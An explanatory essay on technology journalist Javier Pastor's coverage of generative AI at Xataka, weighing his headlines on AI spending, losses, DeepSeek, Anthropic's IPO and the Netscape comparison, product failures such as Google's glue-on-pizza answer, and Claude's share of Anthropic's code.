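# Javier Pastor's journalism on generative AI at Xataka

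## Javier Pastor, Xataka and the published record

Javier Pastor is a technology journalist and senior editor at Xataka, a Spanish-language technology news site. Much of his recent work concerns generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or code after learning patterns from large collections of examples) and the companies that sell it. In June 2026, his Spanish author profile at Xataka, *Javier Pastor*, showed a count of 10,069 published items. In it, he describes himself as an "informático", a computer scientist, who became a technology journalist. He writes that he also keeps a personal blog, Incognitosis, because he likes writing about technology too much to do it in only one place.

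A few terms recur constantly in his articles. A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, learns to predict text, and its developers then adjust it to follow instructions. AI companies count and bill a model's input and output in tokens, which are small pieces of text. "Tokenwasting", a word from one of his June 2026 headlines, means paying for tokens to no purpose. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. People who speak of an AI bubble believe that investment in AI and the value of AI companies exceed what the companies' future earnings can justify.

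### The site and its English edition

Xataka began in 2004. On the staff page of its English edition, Xataka On, the publisher calls it the leading technology news website in Spanish and claims more than 29 million monthly unique users, without explaining how it counted them. Even so, Pastor clearly writes for a broad public, and most of his readers have presumably never worked in AI or finance.

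Xataka's owner is Webedia, a French online media company based in Levallois-Perret, outside Paris, and owned by the Fimalac group. Webedia also runs the French film site AlloCiné and the games site Jeuxvideo.com. Its Spanish business was still called WeblogsSL when one contributor started there in 2008, by his account in the profile Xataka On's *Albertini*. Webedia's *More Space, More Show, More FYNG*, on the group's news page, cites data from the measurement firm GfK that rank it as the second-largest publishing media group in Spain, and announces the launch of Xataka Argentina in October 2024.

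Xataka On opened in 2024 as the site's first publication in English, and its staff page credits Pastor with 264 articles. These are probably translations, although neither the staff page nor the author profiles mention translation as a practice. Pastor's English listing shows 24 headlines between 19 June and 30 July 2024, and 17 of them also appear, word for word, under the name of his colleague Alba Mora. Mora mentions a "writing and translating career" in her profile and has 1,599 articles to her name, nearly three times as many as the next most prolific member of staff, on subjects ranging from cactus extinction to foldable phones. One of the shared headlines, about Google's answer to a Microsoft feature, ends "At First Glance, I Prefer Google", where the "I" can hardly refer to both writers.

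Pastor most likely wrote these pieces in Spanish and Mora translated them into English. The other seven headlines have no second name, so another colleague may have translated them, or Pastor may have written them in English himself. Either way, the exact wording of an English article is weak evidence of how Pastor phrased something, and the Spanish original is a better source where one exists. In his Spanish financial coverage, *billón* is easy to misread as "billion", but it means a million million, so a June 2026 headline about SpaceX seeking a value of 1.75 *billones* of dollars refers to $1.75 trillion.

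### From hardware to AI

Pastor lists his specialities as hardware, operating systems and cryptocurrencies in his English profile, Xataka On's *Javier Pastor*. By June 2026, his Spanish profile no longer includes hardware and emphasises AI, listing operating systems, cryptocurrencies "y especialmente" ("and especially") AI.

It is tempting to read this as a change of beat between 2024 and 2026. The headlines make that harder to believe.

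The Spanish profile shows 23 headlines from 29 May to 8 June 2026, the last of them incomplete. How many are about AI depends on the rule used. Under a strict rule, a headline counts only if it contains the word AI (*IA* in Spanish) or names a generative AI product or a company whose main business is making one, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Eight headlines qualify. Including everything else Xataka filed in its robotics and AI section adds an article on French data centres and one on the future of programming, for a total of 10. Also counting articles with AI in their web address adds one on Xiaomi's profits and one on computer makers' results, for a total of 12. The strict rule is the easiest to repeat but probably undercounts. Even the broadest count leaves out an article on data centres in orbit, which may well be about AI computing.

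Pastor's other articles from those eleven days covered Bitcoin's fall, AMD's pitch to people who cannot afford a new PC, Apple's cheap laptop, a laser that kills mosquitoes, and the Bank of Spain's advice to keep 70 euros in cash at home. He was still writing about hardware, even if his profile no longer mentioned it.

Under the strict rule, about 30 of the 64 English headlines dated from 23 April to 6 August 2024 count as AI stories, nearly half. The count could vary by a headline or two, depending on whether one includes things like a chatbot for video games. AI therefore took up a larger share of the English listing than it would of the Spanish one two years later, even though Pastor's English profile did not mention AI at the time. An earlier copy of the profile, which Xataka On had online in July 2024 when he had 54 English articles, lists the same three specialities above a similar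 run of stories about ChatGPT, Apple Intelligence and Microsoft's Copilot.

The two shares are hard to compare. The English edition ran about four of his pieces a week in those months, while the Spanish sample has about two a day, so someone was selecting pieces and may have favored AI stories because they appeal to readers abroad. The 23 headlines are also a tiny fraction of 10,069. Still, the sensible reading is that his profile was updated well after his work had changed. That makes it poor evidence of when his attention shifted, though it is good evidence of how he presents himself in 2026.

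### Reports, interviews, analysis and opinion

An author page lists different kinds of text together. In news reports, Pastor relays facts that others established or announced, and in interviews he presents the views of the people he talked to. In analyses he argues for an interpretation of the facts, and in signed opinion pieces he gives his own view. Only the analyses and opinion pieces are straightforward evidence of his position, but a single article can combine all four within a few paragraphs.

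*Anthropic, camina o revienta* (Pastor, 2026), published in the autumn of 2026, combines reported figures with interpretation from its first lines. The article covers the finances of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ahead of its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange. Pastor immediately attributes the figures to the news agency Reuters, so any error in them would be a problem with the reporting he relied on. The headline presents a stark choice between the biggest IPO in history and an unprecedented financial hole. That choice is an interpretation, which a reader could reject while accepting every figure.

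Quotations are easier to misread. The next day, Pastor's *Mi Dot es básicamente una extensión de mí* (2026) covered Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The enthusiastic quotation in the headline, "my Dot is basically an extension of me", is from Derrick Choi, an OpenAI employee. The second half, that OpenAI wants people to stop talking to AI and start handing their lives over to it, is Xataka's description of the company's aim. Someone skimming for Pastor's opinion of agents could easily mistake Choi's words for his. Similarly, in a 2024 headline, Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, is sure that LLMs will not replicate human intelligence. Pastor's decision to report this has some significance, but the prediction is LeCun's.

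Claims are harder still to assess when it is unclear who is making them. *La nueva idea de uno de los creadores de ChatGPT* (Pastor, 2026) covers a project by Diogo Almeida, formerly of OpenAI, for an AI that cannot write. The headline adds that this is precisely its advantage, but readers cannot tell from the headline alone whether that is Pastor's assessment or Almeida's sales pitch without the quotation marks. The headline also calls Almeida "one of the creators of ChatGPT", while the article's opening describes him more narrowly as a co-author of InstructGPT, an OpenAI study on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the outputs its developers want.

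Other lines have no visible source except Pastor himself. In early June 2026, one headline on his page called the European Union's plan for digital sovereignty "a marvellous utopia", and another said that data centres in space look like a crackpot idea but make much more sense than they seem to. The sarcasm of the first is aimed at a government plan, while the second is generous towards a scheme that many readers would laugh at, which is a reason not to assume that he opposes whatever the industry proposes. Both are only headlines, though, which limits them as evidence.

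### Why a headline is weak evidence

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic confidentially submitted draft paperwork for a stock-market listing. Fiegerman (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*, reported the filing, the valuation of $965 billion, and the chance that Anthropic would go public before its rival OpenAI. Pastor's article appeared the next day. Its headline on his author page compares the listing to that of the web browser company Netscape in 1995 and calls the resemblance worrying.

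The article's web address is worded quite differently. Written as a sentence, it reads: Anthropic has got ahead of OpenAI in the race to go public, terrible news for Sam Altman (OpenAI's chief executive).

The headline and the web address frame the story differently. In the headline, Anthropic's success is a warning sign for the whole market, while in the address Anthropic is winning and its competitor should worry. Someone who saw only the headline would think Pastor feared a bubble, and someone who saw only the address would take him for a reporter on a corporate rivalry. The article may well contain both ideas. The address suggests that somebody framed the piece differently at some stage, but it does not show whether Pastor or an editor wrote either version. The comparison was not necessarily Pastor's own either. *Top analyst sees ‘opening of the floodgates for the IPO market’* (O'Brien,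 2026), published the same day, already reported that people were making comparisons with the dotcom bubble.

The Netscape piece is typical. Of the 22 complete entries on the June 2026 page, 15 have a web address whose wording differs from the headline. The headline matches the address in all six entries from 4 to 8 June, but in only one of the sixteen from 29 May to 3 June. We would expect this pattern if Xataka replaced headlines a few days after publication and left the addresses unchanged. *El sueño de los 2 billones de dólares se evapora* (Andrés, 2026), a colleague's article about Anthropic's share sale, is some evidence against this explanation, or at least against it being the whole explanation. It has the same kind of mismatch, yet its page data give the same time for publication and last modification. Perhaps the desk sometimes changes a headline before publication, or perhaps the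 system does not log a new headline as a modification. In any case, the practice belongs to the site rather than to Pastor alone.

Sometimes the change between an article's web address and its headline affects how strong a claim looks. An item of 3 June 2026 concerns an interactive website that tracks whether AI is profitable. The address describes a site built to answer "the question of our time", but the headline treats the question as settled, describing the site as a summary of AI's immense waste of money and "nonexistent" profitability. Anyone who cited the headline as Pastor's considered view of AI finances would be relying on a word that he may not have chosen. Without the article itself, the headline establishes only that Xataka published a piece under his name on that date and at some point promoted it in those terms.

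Attributing an article to Pastor requires checking the full name. The staff page of Xataka On lists four men called Javier, and two of them cover subjects close to his. They are Javier Lacort, who writes long pieces on technology, business and society, and Javier Márquez, who wrote the site's article on the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra llega como el gran salto de OpenAI* (Márquez, 2026) presents the model as a great leap that will also be harder to supervise. A hurried reader could easily credit that framing to Pastor, who also covers OpenAI.

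## Evidence from company finances: spending, losses and Chinese competition

Pastor's argument that AI costs more than it earns developed slowly. In his 2024 articles, he counts what technology companies spend and rarely asks what they get back. The argument is much clearer in several headlines from late May and early June 2026.

### Microsoft's spending and its partnership with OpenAI

In *Microsoft Already Knows How to Conquer the AI World* (16 May 2024), Pastor starts with Microsoft's announcement of a $4.3 billion investment in France. The plan included a data centre with up to 25,000 advanced GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. He adds the company's recent announcements in other countries and reaches a total of close to $28 billion in seven months, excluding Thailand, for which there was no figure. The headline describes this as nearly $30 billion "spent", although Microsoft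 had only promised much of it.

The article gives no revenue figure, so readers cannot conclude from it that AI loses money. Pastor calls the sum colossal but interprets it as a bid to lead the AI sector and win the goodwill of governments that want jobs.

Four weeks later, in *Microsoft's Agreement With OpenAI Was Only the First Step*, he put Microsoft's investments at more than $30 billion for data centres and $10 billion for OpenAI. He also cited over $180 billion in acquisitions under chief executive Satya Nadella, but the largest he named were a games publisher and LinkedIn, which have little to do with generative AI. Relying on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, he mainly argued that Microsoft was using OpenAI's technology while preparing to do without it. Microsoft had released Phi-3, a model small enough for a phone, and hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind,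 whose team was building a much larger model called MAI-1. Pastor put "(Probably)" in the headline and admitted that nobody outside Microsoft knew how good MAI-1 was.

Pastor became less cautious as the quarrel between Microsoft and OpenAI grew. In late 2024, in *Trouble in Partnership Paradise*, he relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI was not satisfied with Microsoft's $13 billion, wanted more computing power at a lower price, and had signed a $10 billion deal with Oracle. In 2025, in *Microsoft Bet Big on OpenAI to Stay in the Game*, he wrote that the breakup "looks inevitable". Microsoft wanted a larger stake than OpenAI would give, and OpenAI risked losing $20 billion if it did not become a for-profit company by the end of the year.

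OpenAI and Microsoft loosened their partnership but did not break up. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement under which Microsoft supported OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In April 2026 the two companies ended their exclusive arrangement. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), OpenAI could now sell through any cloud provider, while Microsoft kept a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032 and remained its main cloud partner. Pastor was right that the two would drift apart, but "get rid of" and "inevitable" were too strong.

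Pastor's 2024 articles lacked a comparison of costs with earnings, which later came out in court. Windows Central's *Microsoft made $30 billion from OpenAI in 2 years* reported testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit that put Microsoft's revenue from the partnership at about $30 billion and its costs at about $100 billion. That looks terrible, though any data centres the money bought can keep generating revenue for years.

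### DeepSeek, China and Russia

Early in 2025, Pastor thought a cheaper competitor had shown that American companies were paying far more than they needed to. *We Knew That Big Tech Had a Problem With the Costs* covers DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Pastor cites press reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 model in two months for $5.58 million. OpenAI's Sam Altman had put the cost of GPT-4 at around $100 million, so Pastor calculates that V3 was nearly 18 times cheaper to produce.

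He also compares what developers pay to use the models:

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, promotional price | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek V3, from 8 February 2025 | $0.27 | $1.10 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10 |
| DeepSeek R1 ("reasoning" model) | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| OpenAI o1 ("reasoning" model) | $15 | $60 |

The prices are stronger evidence than the training figures. Pastor warns that V3's price was promotional, but even after the increase V3 would cost about a ninth as much as GPT-4o. He attributes the claim that R1 outperforms o1 to DeepSeek's own tests. The training figures are harder to compare because the $5.58 million covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and failed experiments. Pastor asks near the start whether DeepSeek's achievement is real but never raises this problem.

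His conclusions are more modest than the headline, which says that DeepSeek has shown the extent of Big Tech's cost problem. He expects lower prices for users and developers and an awkward time for DeepSeek's rivals. He does not say that American companies would, or should, stop building data centres.

Investors reacted more strongly. On 27 January 2025 technology shares fell 5.8% and the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17%, before a partial recovery the next day, according to *Deconstructing DeepSeek's AI disruption* (2025) by Funcas, a Spanish economic research foundation. The Brussels think tank Bruegel later judged that investors had concluded "somewhat prematurely" that DeepSeek had broken the scaling law, the pattern in which models improve with more computing power and data.

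American spending kept growing. In August 2026, *La extraña economía de la inteligencia artificial* (Dans, 2026) cited a Washington Post analysis of Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, could almost vanish in 2026 and reach minus $125 billion in 2027. So these companies did not cut spending in response to cheap Chinese models. Those models may still have made the spending harder to recover, since Funcas expected cheaper models to make AI harder to profit from and applications easier to build. That part of Pastor's argument is better supported than the 18-to-1 comparison.

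His view of China in 2026 is less clear. On 8 June Xataka published his article on Russia under a headline calling it the great absentee from the AI race, with neither chips nor talent and a powerful ally that gives it only the leftovers. The ally is presumably China. If so, the headline implies that China has valuable AI resources and prefers to keep them. It also implies that a country needs chips to compete at all, which sits uneasily with the idea that DeepSeek had made heavy spending unnecessary. But one headline about Russia is weak evidence of how good Pastor thinks Chinese chips or open-weight models are.

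### Wasted tokens

The 2026 headlines focus less on the companies that build AI and more on the customers who pay for it. On 29 May, Xataka ran his piece on Amazon's "new problem" with its workers, whom the company was asking not to use AI just for the sake of using it. According to the article's web address, Amazon had previously wanted them never to stop. In another headline four days later, "tokenmaxxing" had given way to "tokenwasting", with waste at unprecedented levels, and the web address included the stronger claim that most tokens go to waste.

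There was good evidence that people were tokenmaxxing, or using as many tokens as possible, for bad reasons. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely described developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce who wasted tokens on purpose because their employers treated AI usage as a target. An engineer at Meta had built a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by token use. When employees get credit for usage itself, the easiest way to earn it is to give the model pointless work.

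Wasted tokens bring in revenue just as useful ones do, so sales can grow faster than the benefit to customers, and a customer who notices the waste can cut the bill without losing anything. By late July, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (2026) was describing a "summertime backlash" against the springtime hype, so Pastor's headline was early and probably right about the direction. Showing that *most* tokens are wasted would require figures from many ordinary customers, because a few large companies with usage targets are unlikely to be typical.

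### Losses and how to read them

The day after the tokenwasting piece, Pastor published an article about a website that tracks AI's profitability, which the headline calls nonexistent. Altman conceded part of the point that week when he called the amount of spending the most valid criticism of AI at the moment, as one of Pastor's colleagues reported in *Sam Altman, sobre el derroche OpenAI* (de Luis, 2026).

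"Nonexistent" is still too sweeping. Pastor's own headline of 1 June says that computer makers were having historic results, though not because of computers, and the article's web address gives AI servers as the reason. Some companies earn money from what others spend on AI. The claim makes more sense if it is about the companies that develop the models and sell access to them.

OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than half its revenue, and held $73 billion in cash, according to Qué!'s *OpenAI reconoce pérdidas de 3.700 millones en Q1 2026* (2026). At that rate, the cash would last almost five years. The rate is unlikely to stay the same, but OpenAI is not about to run out of money.

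In October, Pastor's Xataka colleague Andrés (2026) reported in *Problemas en el horizonte* that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $50 billion, when the figure in circulation had been nearly $70 billion. He discusses the gap under a heading about two ways of counting the same thing, so some of it may be a matter of definition. Even the lower figure is more than two-thirds above what the first quarter implies for a full year, since revenue then was less than $7.4 billion. In December another colleague, Mohorte (2026), in *OpenAI tiene mala pinta*, found the conclusions of a Financial Times report on OpenAI's finances disturbing, so Pastor is clearly not the only pessimist at Xataka.

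Annual losses are arguably the wrong measure of an AI company's finances. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and then brings in $2 billion more than it costs to run. If the company spends $3 billion developing the next model in the same year, it reports a $1 billion loss, although the first model earned back twice its development cost. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* describes this possibility, which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both put forward. Epoch AI tested it on GPT-5 and found that even whether the model was profitable to run depends on how one measures profit. The argument also relies on each new model earning back its larger development cost, and nobody can know whether the latest one will.

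Enrique Dans, a Spanish business professor, defends the spending on other grounds. He says companies are buying a strategic option, paying enormous sums now for the right to compete later, before anyone knows whether the value will lie in models, chips, agents or something else. Dans argues that companies may be building too much collectively, but that arriving late could cost any one of them far more than overinvesting.

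That explains well why Microsoft or Google would accept negative cash flow, since they have other profitable businesses. It is less reassuring for OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not. An option can also be overpriced, and companies have to pay for this one again every year. Dans himself thinks a bubble is perfectly possible, and that companies can build useful infrastructure during one.

### Whether Pastor predicts a crash

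None of the complete headlines about AI on Pastor's June 2026 author page contains *burbuja*, the Spanish word for bubble. The word appears on that page in the web address of an article about Bitcoin, which refers to the cryptocurrency bubble cracking. His 2025 articles on DeepSeek and on Microsoft's quarrel with OpenAI do not use the English word "bubble".

Instead, he raises doubts about particular prices and leaves the outcome open. On 4 June, a Xataka headline contrasted the valuation SpaceX was seeking with analysts' view that it was worth less than half that. SpaceX owns the AI company xAI, but the lower estimate is the analysts' own. The headline of his autumn article on Anthropic allowed for two opposite outcomes. The 3 June headline on AI's profitability is the harshest of the group, but it concerns the present, and someone can believe that AI loses money today without believing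 that the market will collapse.

A column by an economist in the Catalan newspaper Ara disputes a stronger claim than this, that AI is a bubble. AI accounts for more than 60% of global investment in start-ups, up from 30% in 2022, and the columnist expects 95% of them to lose their investors' money. But he argues that in a technological race a few winners make up for all the failures, and that a bubble exists only when prices lose all connection with value.

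The definition is reasonable, but the column does not apply it. Whether prices no longer reflect value depends on what investors are paying and what they can expect to earn, and the column gives no figures on either for any company. It also concentrates on the start-ups that will fail, whereas Pastor's examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the most likely winners. If even these companies cannot earn enough to justify their price, a high failure rate among the rest hardly matters.

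### Anthropic and Netscape

In his headline of 2 June, Pastor calls it worrying that Anthropic's IPO resembles Netscape's in 1995. The comparison can support two worries, and the headline doesn't make clear which one he meant.

The first is about the market. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, went public in August 1995, when it was less than 18 months old and had yet to make a lasting profit. It priced its shares at $28, and they closed the first day at $58.25. Investors learned that they could make a fortune from an internet company without earnings. Many more such companies went public, and the market peaked in March 2000 and then crashed. If Anthropic's flotation has the same effect, it marks the point when the public starts buying into AI at prices that profits do not support. On this reading, a crash could still be years away.

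The second worry is that Anthropic, like Netscape, could lose its market to a richer rival. Microsoft, which did not need to make money from browsers, gave its own away with Windows, and Netscape lost most of its market. Anthropic has similar rivals. In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Axios put Anthropic ahead in the AI race, largely because it focused early on business customers, but warned that the lead could be fleeting because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out.

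Anthropic was a far bigger business than Netscape had been. In June, The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue was more than doubling every quarter. But growth is much more expensive for Anthropic, because it has to pay for computing power whenever someone uses Claude, while a browser costs almost nothing to copy for one more user. By late October, Jimenez's *Anthropic* (2026) listed the company's huge spending commitments, slowing sales and growing competition as risks for investors.

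Anthropic's offering was also much larger than Netscape's, which raised about $140 million. Maldonado (2026) reports in *Anthropic fija en 83 dólares el precio de su salida a bolsa* that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors had valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025. The public could buy Netscape shares while the company was small and the boom had years to run. Much of Anthropic's rise in value had already gone to private investors, which leaves less room for growth and puts more money at risk if the price is wrong.

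Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Andrés (2026) reported in *Anthropic salió a bolsa con una subida del 17%* that they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which was 17% above the offer price but 13% below the opening price. On the same day, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 2%, its sixth fall in a row, and the shares of Anthropic's main rivals dropped.

Buyers pay too much in a bubble by definition, so eager buyers are not evidence against one, and this result does not count against Pastor. Netscape's shares more than doubled on their first day, but this was no guide to the dot-com crash of 2000. Only about 5% of Anthropic was on sale, so a small group of enthusiasts could set the price for the whole company. A fall would have been just as hard to interpret, because the market had such a bad week. Better evidence will come from the quarterly accounts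 that Anthropic must now publish, which will show whether its revenue is growing faster than its spending on computing power.

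## Evidence from models and workplaces: failed products, AGI claims and jobs

Pastor's doubts about AI finances do not settle what he thinks of the software, because a company can lose money on software that works well. His coverage of AI products and of AI at work is better evidence. In the spring and summer of 2024, about eighteen months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, much of that coverage was about things going wrong.

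### Glue on pizza and other failures of 2024

In May 2024 Google began showing users across the United States AI Overviews, short answers written by a language model and placed above the ordinary search results. One recommended adding glue to a pizza to keep the cheese on. On 24 May Xataka published Pastor's article about it, with a headline that traced the advice to an 11-year-old Reddit comment.

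The answer came from a Reddit user's joke, so it was not a hallucination, the term researchers use when a language model makes up facts. Google's system finds pages relevant to a question and passes them to the model, which writes an answer from them. In this case, the model repeated the joke as advice. A better model would have recognized the joke, and a more cautious company would have kept old forum jokes away from cooking questions. Google did restrict its use of such posts by the end of the month. The technology and the launch were both at fault, and the headline does not single out either.

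Stable Diffusion 3 failed in a different way. On 12 June 2024 Stability AI released a compact version of the image generator, small enough to run on a home computer. Users who asked for a woman lying on grass got tangles of limbs, and the headline of Pastor's article the next day described the bodies as monstrous. Many users thought the model had learned too little about human anatomy because Stability AI had removed nudity from the training images too strictly. The company later admitted that the release had not fully met its standards. If the users were right, the problem was how Stability AI had prepared this model, since some of its older models drew people better.

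According to the headline of 14 June, Big Tech is realising that its AI "can't keep messing up on this scale". Microsoft had just postponed Recall, a Windows feature that takes regular screenshots of what the user is doing, after security researchers attacked it. That may be one of the mistakes Pastor had in mind.

Apple's AI disappointed because it fell short of what the company had promised. Xataka's headline of 11 June 2024 called Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, an ambitious bid. A day later another of Pastor's headlines called it the perfect excuse to sell more iPhones. By 30 July, when Apple had started to release the first features to testers, Xataka was calling it "everything but revolutionary". Those features could rewrite and summarise text, but they didn't include the image generator or the more capable Siri assistant that Apple had shown in June. In March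 2025 Apple postponed the new Siri, which it had already advertised, and the delay supports Pastor's suspicion of the marketing.

The phrase "so far" appears in three of these headlines. Google's search revolution was a disaster "so far", Apple's AI was unrevolutionary "so far", and on 20 June Microsoft's AI PCs had "so far" delivered on everything except AI. The exact phrase may be the translator's, but a translator is unlikely to have added the reservation three times without something like it in the Spanish. It suggests that Pastor expected the products to improve.

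Not all his complaints were about companies overselling. One headline, from 24 June 2024, criticised the models themselves, calling ChatGPT and its rivals boring and dull and warning that making them funny would not be easy. Another, from 5 August, said OpenAI had an almost flawless detector for AI-written text but did not want to sell it. "Almost flawless" was generous, because the detector looked for a hidden statistical pattern that OpenAI could put into ChatGPT's output. It could not identify text from other companies' models, and OpenAI acknowledged that rewording the text with another model could defeat it.

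### LeCun, AGI and the Riemann hypothesis

On the same day as the glue article, Xataka published Pastor's piece on Yann LeCun's prediction that LLMs would not replicate human intelligence. In a Financial Times interview that week, LeCun had argued that LLMs had a poor grasp of logic, did not understand the physical world, had no lasting memory and could not plan. In his view, more data and computing power would not fix this, because the problem was learning from text alone. He was working instead on systems that learn how the world behaves, and he thought they might need ten years to reach human level.

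Although Pastor doubts AI companies, his headlines from the following weeks do not show that he adopted this argument against scaling as a route to AGI. On 20 June he covered the new company of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, whose goal was a superintelligence with "nuclear"-level safety. On 25 July he covered Elon Musk's cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips for training AI, which was then the most direct bet on scaling anyone had made. Xataka put quotation marks around Musk's boast that it was the world's "most powerful". All three headlines report what a famous person believes or wants, and none gives Pastor's own opinion on AGI.

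LeCun's position looked strongest in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many commentators took its modest improvement as a sign that scaling was reaching its limits. It has looked much weaker since November 2026, when a man working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) and is tied to the prime numbers. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers, which is easy to show. Riemann suspected that every other zero has a real part of exactly one half. The location of those zeros determines how far the primes can deviate from their average spacing, so generations of mathematicians tried to prove the hypothesis.

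Pastor's colleague Jiménez (2026) wrote Xataka's article on the proof, *Este tipo, usando Claude, ha resuelto la hipótesis de Riemann*. It describes dozens of people around the world downloading 14 files between 20 and 22 November and unpacking them on their own computers. In the headline, Jiménez credits "this guy, using Claude" and adds that we now only have to understand how he did it. Euronews credits only Claude in its headline, *Claude resuelve la hipótesis de Riemann y revoluciona las matemáticas* (2026).

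Either way, it is no longer reasonable to say that systems built on LLMs cannot reason. LeCun's broader prediction still stands in a narrower form. Mathematics suits these systems unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof, so developers can reward a model for correct ones, whereas there is no such check for running a household. Proving a theorem also does not require the understanding of physical objects that LeCun thought text could not provide. But few people who read his prediction in 2024 would have expected an LLM to help settle the most famous open problem in mathematics two years later.

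In September 2026, Pastor was still using the sceptics' vocabulary. In his article on Diogo Almeida's AI that cannot write, he explains that an LLM answers by generating one token after another, like a "stochastic parrot". The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who argued that language models string words together by probability without any reference to meaning. LLMs do produce their output token by token, but the phrase also implies that nothing resembling thought lies behind the tokens, and within ten weeks that implication looked wrong. Pastor puts the phrase in quotation marks and uses it to explain a mechanism, so he may not have intended that implication.

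### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

A headline of 5 June 2026 is closer to the opposite extreme. According to Xataka, Anthropic's AI already writes 80% of its own code "because it was inevitable" that AIs would improve themselves. The article's web address has the same wording, so, unlike the Netscape piece, it shows no sign of an earlier, milder headline.

The figure came from Anthropic. Stan's (2026) *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* reported the same day that Claude wrote 80% of the company's production code, the code that runs in its products and systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this came about. Until 2023, its staff wrote code by hand, as at any other technology company. They then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could edit whole files. Agents can now run code and hand hours of work to other agents.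 The last stage, in which Claude designs and trains its own successor, has no date.

Anthropic calls that last stage recursive self-improvement, and says it has not happened and "is not inevitable". This seems to contradict the headline, but the two may be about different things. If "improve themselves" means that an AI company uses its model to help build the next one, that has already happened, and was always likely because programming was one of the first jobs LLMs did well. If it means an AI that no longer needs the engineers, the headline claims more than Anthropic does, even though Anthropic has the most to gain from the claim.

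The word "inevitable" matters because, as Stan reported, Anthropic called in the same paper for a global mechanism for pausing AI development. A pause makes sense only if people can still prevent or delay the outcome, so a reader who took the word literally would see no point in one.

The 80% figure also proves less than it seems to, because writing code is only part of improving a model. Someone still has to decide which experiments to run and whether the results mean anything. Anthropic also reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. If the two figures cover the same code, an engineer who used to ship 100 lines now ships 800, of which Claude writes 640 and the engineer writes 160. People at Anthropic would then be writing more code than before, in addition to the much larger amount Claude writes. The increase could mean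 far more useful software or code that is longer than it needs to be, and counting lines cannot show which.

Anthropic also had an interest in large numbers, since it sells coding agents and had filed for its stock-market listing four days before the article appeared. Elsewhere Pastor is quick to notice such interests, so it is a little surprising that he used the figure in his headline without distancing himself from it.

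Later events supported the headline more than the caution. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that Claude's share of the company's code had reached 90% by November and that Anthropic saw a drastic acceleration as "imminent". The rise from 80% to 90% halved the share that people write.

### Executives, manifestos and an AI that cannot write

Six days before the "inevitable" headline, Pastor published a piece about bosses. According to its headline, "it's not your imagination" that your CEO has developed delusions of grandeur about AI, and this is part of a pattern. The article's web address is harsher but refers only to technology CEOs, describing them as having a problem with "AI psychosis". That is an informal term, not a recognised medical diagnosis, for cases in which conversations with a chatbot feed a person's delusions. Applied to executives,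 it is presumably a joke with the serious point that people who talk all day to an agreeable machine may come to overrate their ideas.

Pastor wrote two similar articles within days of the CEO piece. The day before it, he covered Amazon asking its staff not to use AI for its own sake. Two days after it, he covered Tesla engineers' comments on the company's driving software, with the quotation "we have all seen it fail". Tesla's software is not generative AI, but all three headlines present management as carried away and employees as either knowing better or having to live with the results.

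Pastor brings the same suspicion to a manifesto in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presents himself as an optimist about AI who puts people first. *Mark Zuckerberg se ha propuesto ser el único CEO no-apocalíptico y humanista* (Pastor, 2026), published in August, opens with a count of the manifesto's words. "People" appears 69 times in 6,578 words, or about once every 95 words, which Pastor finds suspicious. He adds in the headline that whether we believe Zuckerberg is another matter. The word count makes a good opening for an article but is poor evidence of insincerity, because a sincere manifesto about people would also use the word often. Meta's history with its users' data would be a better reason for doubt.

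By September Pastor was taking the quality of the models almost for granted. The headline of *OpenAI y Anthropic tienen un problema* (Pastor, 2026) calls the new cheap models from Google and Meta "too good" already. He writes that the contest had seemed to be about which model was the most intelligent, but was now shifting to a different measure. Judging by the headline, that measure is how much intelligence a customer gets for the price. In 2024 he had been writing about AI too unreliable to trust with a pizza, whereas now he was writing about good AI becoming cheap enough to be a problem for OpenAI and Anthropic.

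Pastor's article on Almeida's project is the best test of how he treats a seller's claims, because the product is unusual and some of the numbers are very large. Almeida's company, TypeSafe AI, makes a model called Jev. A program sends Jev unstructured information and a list of permitted answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. In Pastor's example, a program could use Jev to assess whether a payment may be fraudulent, whether a person should review it and how urgent the alert is. An LLM has to write its reply token by token, whereas Jev can calculate many decisions in parallel.

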